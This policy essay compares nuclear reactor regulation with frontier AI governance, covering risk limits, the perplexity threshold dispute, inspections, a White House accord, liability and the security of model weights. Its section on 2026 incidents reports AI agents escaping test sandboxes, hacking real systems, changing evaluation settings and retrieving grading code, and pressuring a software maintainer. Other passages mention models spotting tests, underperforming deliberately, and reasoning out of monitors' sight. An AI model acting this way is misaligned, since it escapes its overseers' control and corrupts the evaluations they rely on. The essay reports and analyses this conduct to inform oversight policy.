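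Suppose the developer wants to prove the point by testing alone. If each trial has a probability *p* of ending in catastrophe, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95 per cent confident that the true risk is no higher than *p*, the developer needs that chance to be 5 per cent or less. For small *p*, this requires *n* ≈ 3/*p*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With *p* at 1 in 200,000, the developer needs about 600,000 trials without a failure. One failure would raise the number to about 950,000.

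The limit covers everything that happens because of the release, so a proper trial would be a whole deployment, with all its users and attackers. Testing one conversation at a time does not help. If the model has a billion conversations over its life, each conversation's equal share of the risk is 1 in 200 trillion, and the tester needs 600 trillion clean conversations.

The trials would also have to be representative. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that no developer can put a model into every situation it might meet, and that models increasingly notice when they are being tested. In a recent OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about a test's purpose heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they notice a test. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the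 tests were useful for ranking models. They could not establish a failure rate, certainly not one as small as 1 in 200,000.

Reactors would also fail this kind of examination. Proving the core-damage goal from experience alone would take 30,000 reactor-years without a damaged core, which is more than three centuries for the present American fleet. Engineers instead estimate the risk by analysing a reactor's components. Pumps, valves and diesel generators fail often enough across many plants to give measured failure rates, and engineers understand the physics well enough to work out what happens when several fail together. The resulting estimate is uncertain and only as good as the list of possible accidents behind it, but most of its inputs come from observation.

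Model developers have no comparable parts list. A model's behaviour comes from a vast number of weights that nobody designed individually, and researchers cannot yet list the ways it might fail or measure how often each failure occurs. The next model may behave differently enough that records from the last one are a poor guide. Every copy of a model also has the same weights, so a prompt that defeats one copy's safeguards will probably defeat the others, much as the flood disables both pumps. Developers can measure the safeguards around a model, such as how many dangerous requests get past a filter. But attackers search for requests that will get through, and a disguised request that gets past the filter may also get past the monitor behind it.

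The NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals because nobody could say how often people would attempt it, and it handles sabotage under separate security rules. Several of the catastrophes that people fear from AI, including biological and cyber attacks, would also start with deliberate acts. A single risk figure for a model would have to include the risk of deliberate attack, which the NRC declined to quantify for reactors.

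### The perplexity dispute

Nobody can measure a model's risk directly, so developers have turned to limiting capability. In late 2026 they disagreed publicly about how to measure capability, and on 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using a metric called perplexity.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Log-perplexity, also called loss, is the average of −log *p* over a long text that the model has not seen, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to 2.1 tokens.

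The Hindustan Times article *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI's test text is a snapshot of its own code. On that text, GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. When OpenAI moved to a model at about 0.76, it began getting groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but says in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that he does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross the first one until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A week later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for flexible limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic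 Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but pointed out that loss reflects only pretraining and leaves out reinforcement learning. His comparison of OpenAI's models, which IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reproduces, shows how much this matters. The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

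| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had almost the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

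Kaplan also considers loss easy to game. Companies normally compete to look good on benchmarks, which takes real ability or cheating. Under a limit they would want to look weak, which a firm could do by, for example, neglecting the kind of text the regulator uses to measure loss. A cap on pretraining would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to raise its score in ways nobody intended. Developers could also spend the waiting time finding better training methods, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, and then jump ahead when the limit lifted.

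This is a strong case against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements" and had himself listed the failure to capture gains from reasoning among the drawbacks. Kaplan's alternatives include capability benchmarks, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors working within the firm, and a delay before a developer uses a new model to build its successor. A developer that wants a low score can game the benchmarks too, by trying less hard to bring out what its model can do.

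Other readers preferred to use perplexity as one gauge among several. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz finds it highly useful, though he says it leaves out at least half of what matters and is hard to compare between firms, which split text into tokens differently and train on different data. He quotes an employee of the testing organisation METR, speaking personally, who prefers it to compute because so much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently. McCandlish's figures support that view. Perplexity might be a decent replacement for the 10^26 threshold in deciding which models need close examination. However, nobody knows which dangers appear at which score, and this is a more serious problem than gaming if perplexity is used as a safety limit.

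### Who rewrites the list

Any threshold written into law with current knowledge may prove wrong. Amodei warns from experience with Anthropic's voluntary safety policy that when a company commits to a fixed list of requirements for future models, items that hardly matter can take up 95 per cent of the compliance work, while some of the largest risks are missing from the list. A statute is much harder to amend than a company's own policy. This is partly why he had mixed feelings about SB 1047.

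The usual remedy is to let the legislature name the dangers and leave the technical limits to an expert body that can revise them. Amodei's November 2026 outline for a federal law, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, moves in this direction. As Diario TI explains in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, rather than cap compute, and a qualified agency would set the thresholds. Amodei did not suggest values for them.

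Ball and Ramakrishnan are sceptical that updating a compute threshold is enough. An agency can revise it every month and still have a poor guide to danger if capability no longer depends mainly on training compute. The government also has few people qualified to make the revisions. They make a good argument against giving an agency one number to maintain, but it is much weaker against an agency allowed to change what it measures, as the NRC did when it added risk assessment to its design rules.

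The NRC, however, took eleven years to get from the *Reactor Safety Study* to its safety goals, while the reactors in service changed little. An AI agency would get a new generation of models every few months. It could also loosen its limits as well as tighten them, and a president who wants faster approvals could order it to reconsider them, as Trump did with the NRC's radiation rules. Congress could make loosening a limit harder by requiring the agency to publish its evidence and reasons each time.

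## Checking compliance and making it stick

The NRC checks for itself whether a reactor still meets the terms of its licence. It keeps inspectors at the plant, grades the problems they find, and has decided in advance how to respond to each grade. American AI regulators have no comparable system. They test some models when developers invite them to, and a few states have laws that require developers to report serious incidents.

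### Two inspectors at every plant

Each operating plant has two resident inspectors, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Federal regulations require the owner to give them an office and the same access as its own employees. Employees may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. The inspectors watch repairs and equipment tests, check that valves are in the right position, read the plant's list of known faults and talk to the operators. Specialists from regional offices visit to inspect areas such as fire protection. The owner also reports performance figures every quarter, including the number of unplanned shutdowns.

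The NRC grades each problem by its importance to safety, from Green (very low) through White and Yellow to Red (high). Where it can, it bases the grade on how much the problem raised the estimated chance of core damage. A Green problem raises that chance by less than one in a million per reactor-year, and a Red one by more than one in 10,000, the most the NRC's goal allows for the whole plant.

The grades determine how closely the NRC watches the plant from then on. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), a chapter of its inspection manual, sets out five levels:

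| State of the plant | What the NRC does |
|---|---|
| Only Green findings, or White ones that the owner found itself | Carries on with routine inspections |
| Any other White finding | Inspects the owner's explanation and repairs |
| One Yellow finding | Does the same in more depth, and checks independently how far the problem extends |
| Several Yellow findings or one Red | Carries out a broad special inspection, expects an outside review of the plant's safety culture and a meeting with the commissioners, and obtains written commitments; it may order a shutdown |
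| The NRC no longer trusts the owner to run the plant safely | Orders a shutdown |

An official who wants to depart from this table needs approval from the agency's most senior manager, who must then inform the commissioners. This gives owners some protection from an inspector with a grudge and makes it harder for a sympathetic official to be lenient.

The rule in the first row weakens the incentive not to look for dangers, an incentive that worries Ball and Ramakrishnan in the case of AI. A reactor owner that reports its own White finding has to investigate and fix the fault, but it avoids the extra inspection that would follow if the NRC had found it. This exemption doesn't extend to Yellow findings, so an owner that reports one still faces extra inspection.

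Resident inspectors sometimes miss serious damage. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the pressure. The damage had built up over years with inspectors on site. In late 2001, NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant early and look for the type of crack that caused the leak, but the agency let the plant run until February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner money.

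In March 2026 the NRC adopted a lighter inspection programme. Together with changes from 2025 and proposed cuts in security inspections, it reduces routine inspection hours by 38 per cent. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that the NRC abolished five of the resident inspectors' procedures, moved their most important parts into others, and since 2025 has steered inspectors towards the minimum number of checks under each procedure. In the American Nuclear Society's *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026), the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, justifies the cuts by citing the industry's safety record. Inspection may be one reason that record is good. An NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants had missed.

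### Counting fuel and reporting faults

Anyone who holds special nuclear material in the United States also has to account for it. At a plant that makes fuel, the owner keeps a running total on paper and periodically measures what is really there. The gap between the two is the inventory difference:

ID = (B + R − S) − E

Here B is the amount at the last count, R is what has arrived since, S is what has left, and E is the amount in the new count. Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of highly enriched uranium, receives 120 kg, ships 100 kg and then measures 519.6 kg. It should have 520 kg, so it is 0.4 kg short. Measurements are never exact, so a small gap is normal, but if the standard error of the whole calculation is 0.1 kg, this gap is four standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. For weapons-grade material, a gap triggers an investigation if it exceeds both three standard errors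 and a small fixed weight.

Fuel is easier to track at power reactors, because it comes in numbered assemblies that staff can count. Even so, in 2000 the owner of the Millstone plant in Connecticut noticed that two used fuel rods were missing. Its records last showed them in the storage pool in 1980. Nobody ever found them, and the NRC fined the owner $288,000.

This kind of accounting would not detect the theft of a frontier model. A thief who copies the weights leaves the originals in place, so the accounts would still balance. The developer has to watch who opens the files and how much data leaves its network instead. Chips suit nuclear-style accounting better because they are physical objects that someone can count.

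Reactor owners have to report faults quickly. The federal regulation *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* (eCFR) gives an owner one hour to tell the NRC that it has declared an emergency. The owner has four hours if the reactor's automatic protection system trips while the reactor is running, and eight if it discovers that a main safety barrier is seriously degraded or that something could have prevented a safe shutdown. For the more significant events, the owner must also file a written report within 60 days under *Licensee event report system* (eCFR).

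Almost none of these events hurt anybody. The owner has to report when a safety function could have failed, even if it was never needed. But it doesn't have to report a single broken pump if a working spare could have done the job, which keeps trivial reports from overwhelming the NRC.

### Why owners comply

The NRC can fine an owner roughly $370,000 a day for each violation, but shutdowns are a much bigger threat. An idle 1,000-megawatt reactor loses about $1 million a day in sales (24,000 megawatt-hours at $40 each), and its owner must keep paying staff and debts. Davis-Besse's owner paid a then-record fine of $5.45 million for the damaged lid, but the two-year shutdown cost hundreds of millions.

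The industry also applies pressure through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which Victor recommends as a model for AI. The utilities founded it in December 1979, after a presidential commission told them to set and police their own standards. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes engineers and operators on loan from other utilities. The team watches people work for a couple of weeks and rates the plant. INPO does not publish the ratings, but it presents them at a meeting of the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know about it. The utilities' mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums for damage to plants.

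*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's standard study of INPO, takes its title from utility executives' belief that an accident at the worst plant could ruin the rest. It also shows that INPO could do little without the regulator. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, to little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the utility's directors a scathing account of its management, and under this pressure from the industry the utility's chief executive and president soon left.

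The utilities also share the bill for accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the liability law that General Electric had demanded, put a ceiling on what an owner could owe the public, in order to encourage private investment. Owners now buy $500 million of private insurance for each site, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident costs more, every reactor in the scheme owes up to $158 million, wherever the accident happened. The Congressional Research Service (2025) does the sum for the 95 reactors involved:

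$500 million + 95 × $158.0 million ≈ $15.5 billion

A 5 per cent surcharge can bring the total to about $16.3 billion. Owners pay their share in instalments of up to about $25 million per reactor a year. According to the NRC, a federal court has to approve a plan for who gets paid first if claims look likely to exceed 15 per cent of the pool. If the money runs out, Congress decides whether to provide more.

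The liability cap is a subsidy, and the damage from a large accident could easily exceed it. Compensation for the Fukushima disaster has passed ¥10 trillion, or more than $60 billion. The cap also weakens an owner's incentive to prevent the worst accidents at its own plant, but the pool gives it a direct financial interest in the safety of everyone else's. A company with ten reactors stands to lose $1.58 billion if another company's reactor melts down, so it has good reason to lend INPO its best engineers.

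### What AI regulators get to see

CAISI is the closest thing the US government has to an AI inspectorate, but it relies on developers' agreement. According to the newsletter Superintelligence, it has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, as well as older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that a June 2026 order asks developers for up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before wider release, but rules out any compulsory licence. Government testers may therefore see a nearly finished model for a few weeks, but they do not see the months of internal deployment before that or how the firm runs its own tests.

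The states have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, protects employees who report dangers, and requires regular summaries of the risks from internal deployment. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has a similar law that takes effect the same day, and from 2028 it will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

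The European Union has the strongest powers on paper. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require access to the model's source code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers, restrict a model or have it withdrawn. A voluntary code of practice for developers sets deadlines for reporting incidents based on how serious the harm is.

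| Rule | Deadline for first report | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| NRC, for reactors | 1 to 8 hours | About $370,000 per violation per day |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | 2 to 15 days | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

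The American fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that New York covers, takes in $1 million in less than a day. A European fine could hurt, since 3 per cent of $10 billion in revenue is $300 million.

California also defines frontier models by the threshold of 10^26 operations used in the vetoed SB 1047. That definition may well miss most of the Claude models of 2026, although Anthropic still has duties as a developer.

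### The agents that got out

An incident in July 2026 tested these arrangements. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves using software tools. It had supposedly isolated the agents from one another and from the outside world, but they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 took part in the attack. Most seemed to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. According to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quotes, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers on 19 July, changing the evaluation's settings and retrieving private grading code.

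Anthropic disclosed four cases of its own between 30 July and 9 September. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to hide what they did. Meta also disclosed a testing incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and Google confirmed that Gemini had entered real companies' systems.

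The public learned of most of these cases from the companies. OpenAI evidently noticed its incident late, since hundreds of agents had time to join in. The company may also have had a chance to prevent the incident much earlier. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began.

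California's reporting rule would probably not have helped much. A loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers models that deceive their developers, but it excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour and requires signs of a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in that injures nobody could easily fall outside the rule. The NRC would have required a reactor operator to phone in an equivalent event the same day, because a barrier that was supposed to hold had failed.

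An on-site inspector could plausibly have caught some of this. A competent engineer can check whether a test environment has a route to the internet before the test starts, much as a resident inspector at a nuclear plant checks the position of a valve. The message board presumably left traces in OpenAI's records. And employees whose bosses had ignored their warnings could have taken them to the inspector.

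But agents work far faster than people, so an inspector who reads the records the next morning may be reading about an attack that is already over. Two people could not follow what 1,200 agents were doing without automated monitoring of their own. Government bodies can make mistakes too. In a July test that the UK AI Security Institute ran with internet access on, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

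Inspecting models is also getting harder. Unlike a pump, a model may behave differently when it is being tested, and models increasingly detect tests. When the UK institute replayed its scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but also stated more often in their output that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models now solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which inspectors could otherwise read. Inspectors therefore need test results and also records of what models do in ordinary internal use, which only the developers have for now.

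### The White House accord

The federal government responded with a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The executives were Amodei of Anthropic, Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

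Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that stop it from hacking or otherwise entering systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work and that somebody fixes any faults
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
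- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts on them

The text clearly reflects the summer's hacking, and it covers training, which testing just before release does not. It also marks a shift by the administration. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) explains that officials had distrusted outside evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down. The promises were less of a change for two signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already committed to independent evaluation.

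The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed some with the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Trump set up in October under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, lists them:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire the outside auditor |
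| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards that the controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene the board committee to check compliance |

The accord sets no deadline for auditors to finish their work. Each company picks its own auditor, and there is no common testing method, as Business Standard points out, although the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The auditor reports to the company's board. The accord doesn't require the company to publish the report, send it to the government or delay a model because of it, and a company that ignores the accord faces no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding". According to its text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

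According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Scott Kupor, one of the task force's vice chairs, said the government would not just wait for companies to report that they had done their work. He suggested that auditors could report to boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and enforce the law. The task force is also reviewing how companies report breaches to the government, and its recommendations are due around the beginning of February 2027.

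### Policing each other

Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" because their businesses would be at stake if something went wrong (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). This is essentially the theory behind INPO, and it has some merit. Hacking by a few companies' models brought the whole industry to the White House, and a worse incident could lead to strict laws for every company.

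But under the accord, no company inspects another. Each company's team, auditor and board committee review only that company, and the companies work together only in meetings about standards. INPO's reviewers, by contrast, come from other utilities, walk through the plant and compare it with their own.

Utilities could let engineers from other utilities into their plants because they mostly did not compete. In the 1980s each sold electricity in its own territory at prices a state commission set, so it had no reason to keep a better way of maintaining a pump secret. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, and their training methods are among their most valuable secrets. An OpenAI engineer visiting Anthropic to review safety would also learn a good deal unrelated to safety. An accident at one company might drive customers away from AI in general or to a rival.

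Cooperation among rivals also carries legal risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that setting standards together may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. Congress could exempt safety work from antitrust law, but the accord contains no such exemption and could not create one.

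INPO also had the NRC's backing, as Peach Bottom shows. The Fable 5 affair followed much the same pattern, since Amazon raised the alarm but the government acted on it. Under the accord, a company that discovers a rival's bad practice can raise it at the next meeting or tell the government, but the accord gives the government no power to act. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, and the nuclear history supports his doubt.

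### Liability and private certifiers

AI developers do face lawsuits. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. Kupor has also pointed to existing product-liability law. Courts can award damages without waiting for an agency to write rules, so developers face this threat even where there is little regulation. Liability is a poor deterrent against the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Damages of ten times its value would deter it no more than damages equal to its value.

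The nuclear industry addresses that problem with compulsory insurance. Cristian Trout proposes the same for frontier AI developers in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Developers would be liable, up to a limit, for catastrophes their models caused, even if no one could prove negligence, and they would have to carry insurance. Trout expects the insurers to study the risks, monitor their clients and lobby for stricter regulation, as nuclear insurers have done.

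A shared pool could go with it. If the six signatories of the accord had to match the $15 billion that reactor owners would contribute, each would owe $2.5 billion after a catastrophe at any of them. OpenAI has been raising money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so it could afford that, but the sum is large enough that its directors would want to know what the other five are doing. This would give Trump's policing a financial motive that it now lacks. The pool would still protect less well than the nuclear one, because six companies spread the risk much less than 95 reactors do, and one flaw in widely used software might cause several accidents at once. Claims would also be harder to settle, because the harm may involve a malicious user or an app built by somebody else.

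In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball proposes that government authorise private organisations to set standards for developers and certify those that meet them. Joining would be voluntary, and the reward for certification would be protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of a developer's models. Certifiers could change their standards quickly and hire technical experts at salaries no agency can pay. California took a step in this direction in October 2026, with laws that create a process for validating AI auditors.

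Developers could shop for the most lenient certifier, since they choose it and pay for it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks did much the same with credit-rating agencies, which gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities. As a safeguard, Ball proposes that the government supervise certifiers, with the power to withdraw a careless one's authority. That might work against a small certifier. But if one organisation certifies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, withdrawing its authority would expose all three to lawsuits at once, and officials may hesitate, as the NRC did over Davis-Besse. The proposal also does little to address accidents like those of July 2026, which happened inside the developers' own tests and involved no misuse by customers.

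## Security assistance: which attackers the firm must stop and which the state must

Reactor owners pay for their own guards and AI developers pay for their own network security, but neither can hold off a determined foreign state. Nuclear regulation therefore specifies the strongest attacker an owner must be able to defeat and leaves anything stronger to the government. Nobody has set such a limit for frontier models. Under one, the government would be responsible for stopping the thief people worry about most, a foreign intelligence service that wants the weights.

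### The attacker an owner must beat

The NRC calls this attacker the design basis threat. At a power reactor the main worry is sabotage, which the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014) describes as a deliberate act that could endanger the public through exposure to radiation. The NRC's regulation therefore describes a team of well-trained attackers who are willing to die. They may have automatic weapons, explosives, a vehicle bomb and an accomplice on the staff, and they may attack the plant's computers. The NRC keeps the size of the team secret because attackers who knew it could bring more people.

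At least once every three years, the guards must defend the plant against mock attackers playing this team, who try to reach enough safety equipment to damage the core. Both sides fire lasers instead of bullets. In the 1990s the NRC found serious weaknesses at nearly half the plants it tested, even though the owners knew the date months ahead.

The NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (10 CFR 50.13, 1967) does not require an applicant for a reactor licence to protect the plant against attack or sabotage by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The rule came out of a dispute over two reactors at Turkey Point, near Miami. A local opponent, Paul Siegel, argued that reactors so close to Cuba should be able to survive an attack from there. The AEC answered that defending the country was the job of the armed forces, and in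 1968 a federal appeals court agreed.

The words "other person" became awkward after September 2001, because a terrorist group could count as an enemy of the United States. The NRC toughened the design basis threat, but in 2007 it declined to add hijacked airliners, arguing that the government was responsible for stopping them. So in practice, the owner must defend against whatever a private guard force can reasonably handle. The exemption has survived, and the NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts* repeats it in the licensing rules for new kinds of reactor.

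### Five grades of thief

The closest thing to a design basis threat for AI comes from RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop:

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
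| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 experts, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

They concluded that no developer could reach level 5 without help from national security agencies, and that some of the necessary hardware did not exist yet.

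Among other defences, the RAND researchers recommend limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If the weights take up one terabyte, a thief who can send out 100 megabytes a second needs less than three hours to copy them, but at 100 kilobytes a second it would take about 116 days. Customers would barely notice such a limit, because a server that writes 10,000 tokens a second sends out only about 40 kilobytes a second. But a thief who controls 100 servers could copy a different piece from each and finish in little more than a day, so the developer also has to detect unusual activity.

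Developers have since taken up parts of this scheme. Anthropic effectively wrote its own version of the nuclear rule in May 2025, when it tightened security for its most capable model to cover criminals and most insiders, but not states that specifically targeted the company. The government has moved more slowly. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a later RAND study, checked 126 of the recommended measures against existing security standards and found gaps in some of the most important, such as monitoring what interacts with the weights. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 proposed more intelligence work on AI risks and a centre for sharing information about threats.

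Nuclear plant owners are exempt from defending against foreign states, and copying that exemption unchanged for AI developers would be a mistake. A state that bombed an American reactor would be starting a war, and fear of retaliation protects the plant better than anything its owner could build. But states often steal commercial secrets and rarely face serious consequences. An exempt developer would not have to defend against its most likely serious attacker, and nobody else would be doing so.

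The other half of the nuclear scheme is more useful. A law could require developers to stop attackers up to, for example, level 3, test developers against that standard, and make a named agency responsible for helping them stop attackers above that level. But to keep spies out of a developer's network, the agency would need to know a lot about the network and the people who use it, while an air force can protect a reactor without entering the control room.

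### Suppliers and AI agents

Even the lower levels are hard to maintain. Suppose a thief uses a flaw in software that a developer buys from another company to enter the developer's business systems. If the developer keeps the weights well away from those systems, the thief will not reach them. But salary records and private messages could still help a spy choose which employee to bribe or impersonate.

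RAND's levels may also need revision as AI agents improve, much as the NRC revised its design basis threat after 2001. RAND measured attackers partly by how many experts they had and for how long. If agents can do in half a day what used to take a skilled team weeks, a gang with a level 2 budget may soon be able to attack as effectively as a level 3 syndicate.

### Four ways to divide the work

Mitch and colleagues studied how the United States enforces security in other industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and electricity, and then set out four ways to get developers to protect their models. The last column gives their rating of the security each would achieve.

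| Model | What the firm does | What the government does | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced standard | Registers its models, submits to inspections and reports serious incidents within 72 hours; files a security plan for riskier models | Writes the standard into law, inspects, tests, fines and can suspend operations | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Meets a standard that rises with the sensitivity of the government's data, and hires an approved assessor | Buys only from authorised developers, and withdraws authorisation from careless ones | Medium |
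| Industry certifier | Joins voluntarily, then accepts audits and the certifier's decisions | Sends liaisons who have no vote | Medium-low |
| Self-regulation with state help | Chooses its own protections | Offers intelligence, testing and vetting | Low |

The enforced standard is the only one designed to protect every high-risk model against foreign states, but the proposed version would probably leave many of them out. It requires this protection only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and by McCandlish's account most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer. Those models would fall into the middle tier, which requires basic controls and a yearly audit. The proposed version also goes beyond the standards-and-monitoring model, because the regulator could halt training or deployment until a firm fixed a critical weakness. The regulator could do this only for security failures,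 though that limit might matter little to a firm whose model was suspended.

Authorisation for federal use needs no new law, since the government can set conditions for what it buys. A developer that finds the conditions too strict can give up the contracts. Today some developers sell models to federal agencies through approved cloud services without applying the same controls to the computers where they build the models. The RAND proposal would extend the controls to those computers. For models that handle the most secret data, it would require the equivalent of level 5, which no developer could reach alone in 2024.

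An industry certifier would know the technology best, but it could struggle to discipline its members. The electricity industry had voluntary standards for grid reliability for decades, and some companies ignored parts of them. After the 2003 blackout, which cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, Congress made the standards enforceable.

The ratings are informed guesses. Mitch and colleagues could not find enough public data to tell which kinds of regime produce good security, and they spoke to few current employees of AI companies. Their fourth model is less of an alternative than it appears in the table. If no developer can stop the most capable states on its own, a developer under an enforced standard needs the government's help at least as much as one that regulates itself.

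### What the help consists of

Threat intelligence is information about who is trying to break in and how. Much of it is classified, so the government must either give some of a developer's employees security clearances or remove the secret parts before sharing it. Cleared employees can learn more, but they have to read the material in specially secured rooms and can't repeat it to colleagues without clearances. Some people interviewed for the RAND study complained that what the government sends is sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that dealing with so many agencies is confusing. The study suggests making one agency the main contact, and warns that too much information can overwhelm a security team.

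The government can also help vet staff by searching records that private employers cannot. It already screens transport workers this way, and the FBI checks the criminal records of people who want unescorted access to a reactor. Vetting helps protect against insiders, who can get around many technical defences.

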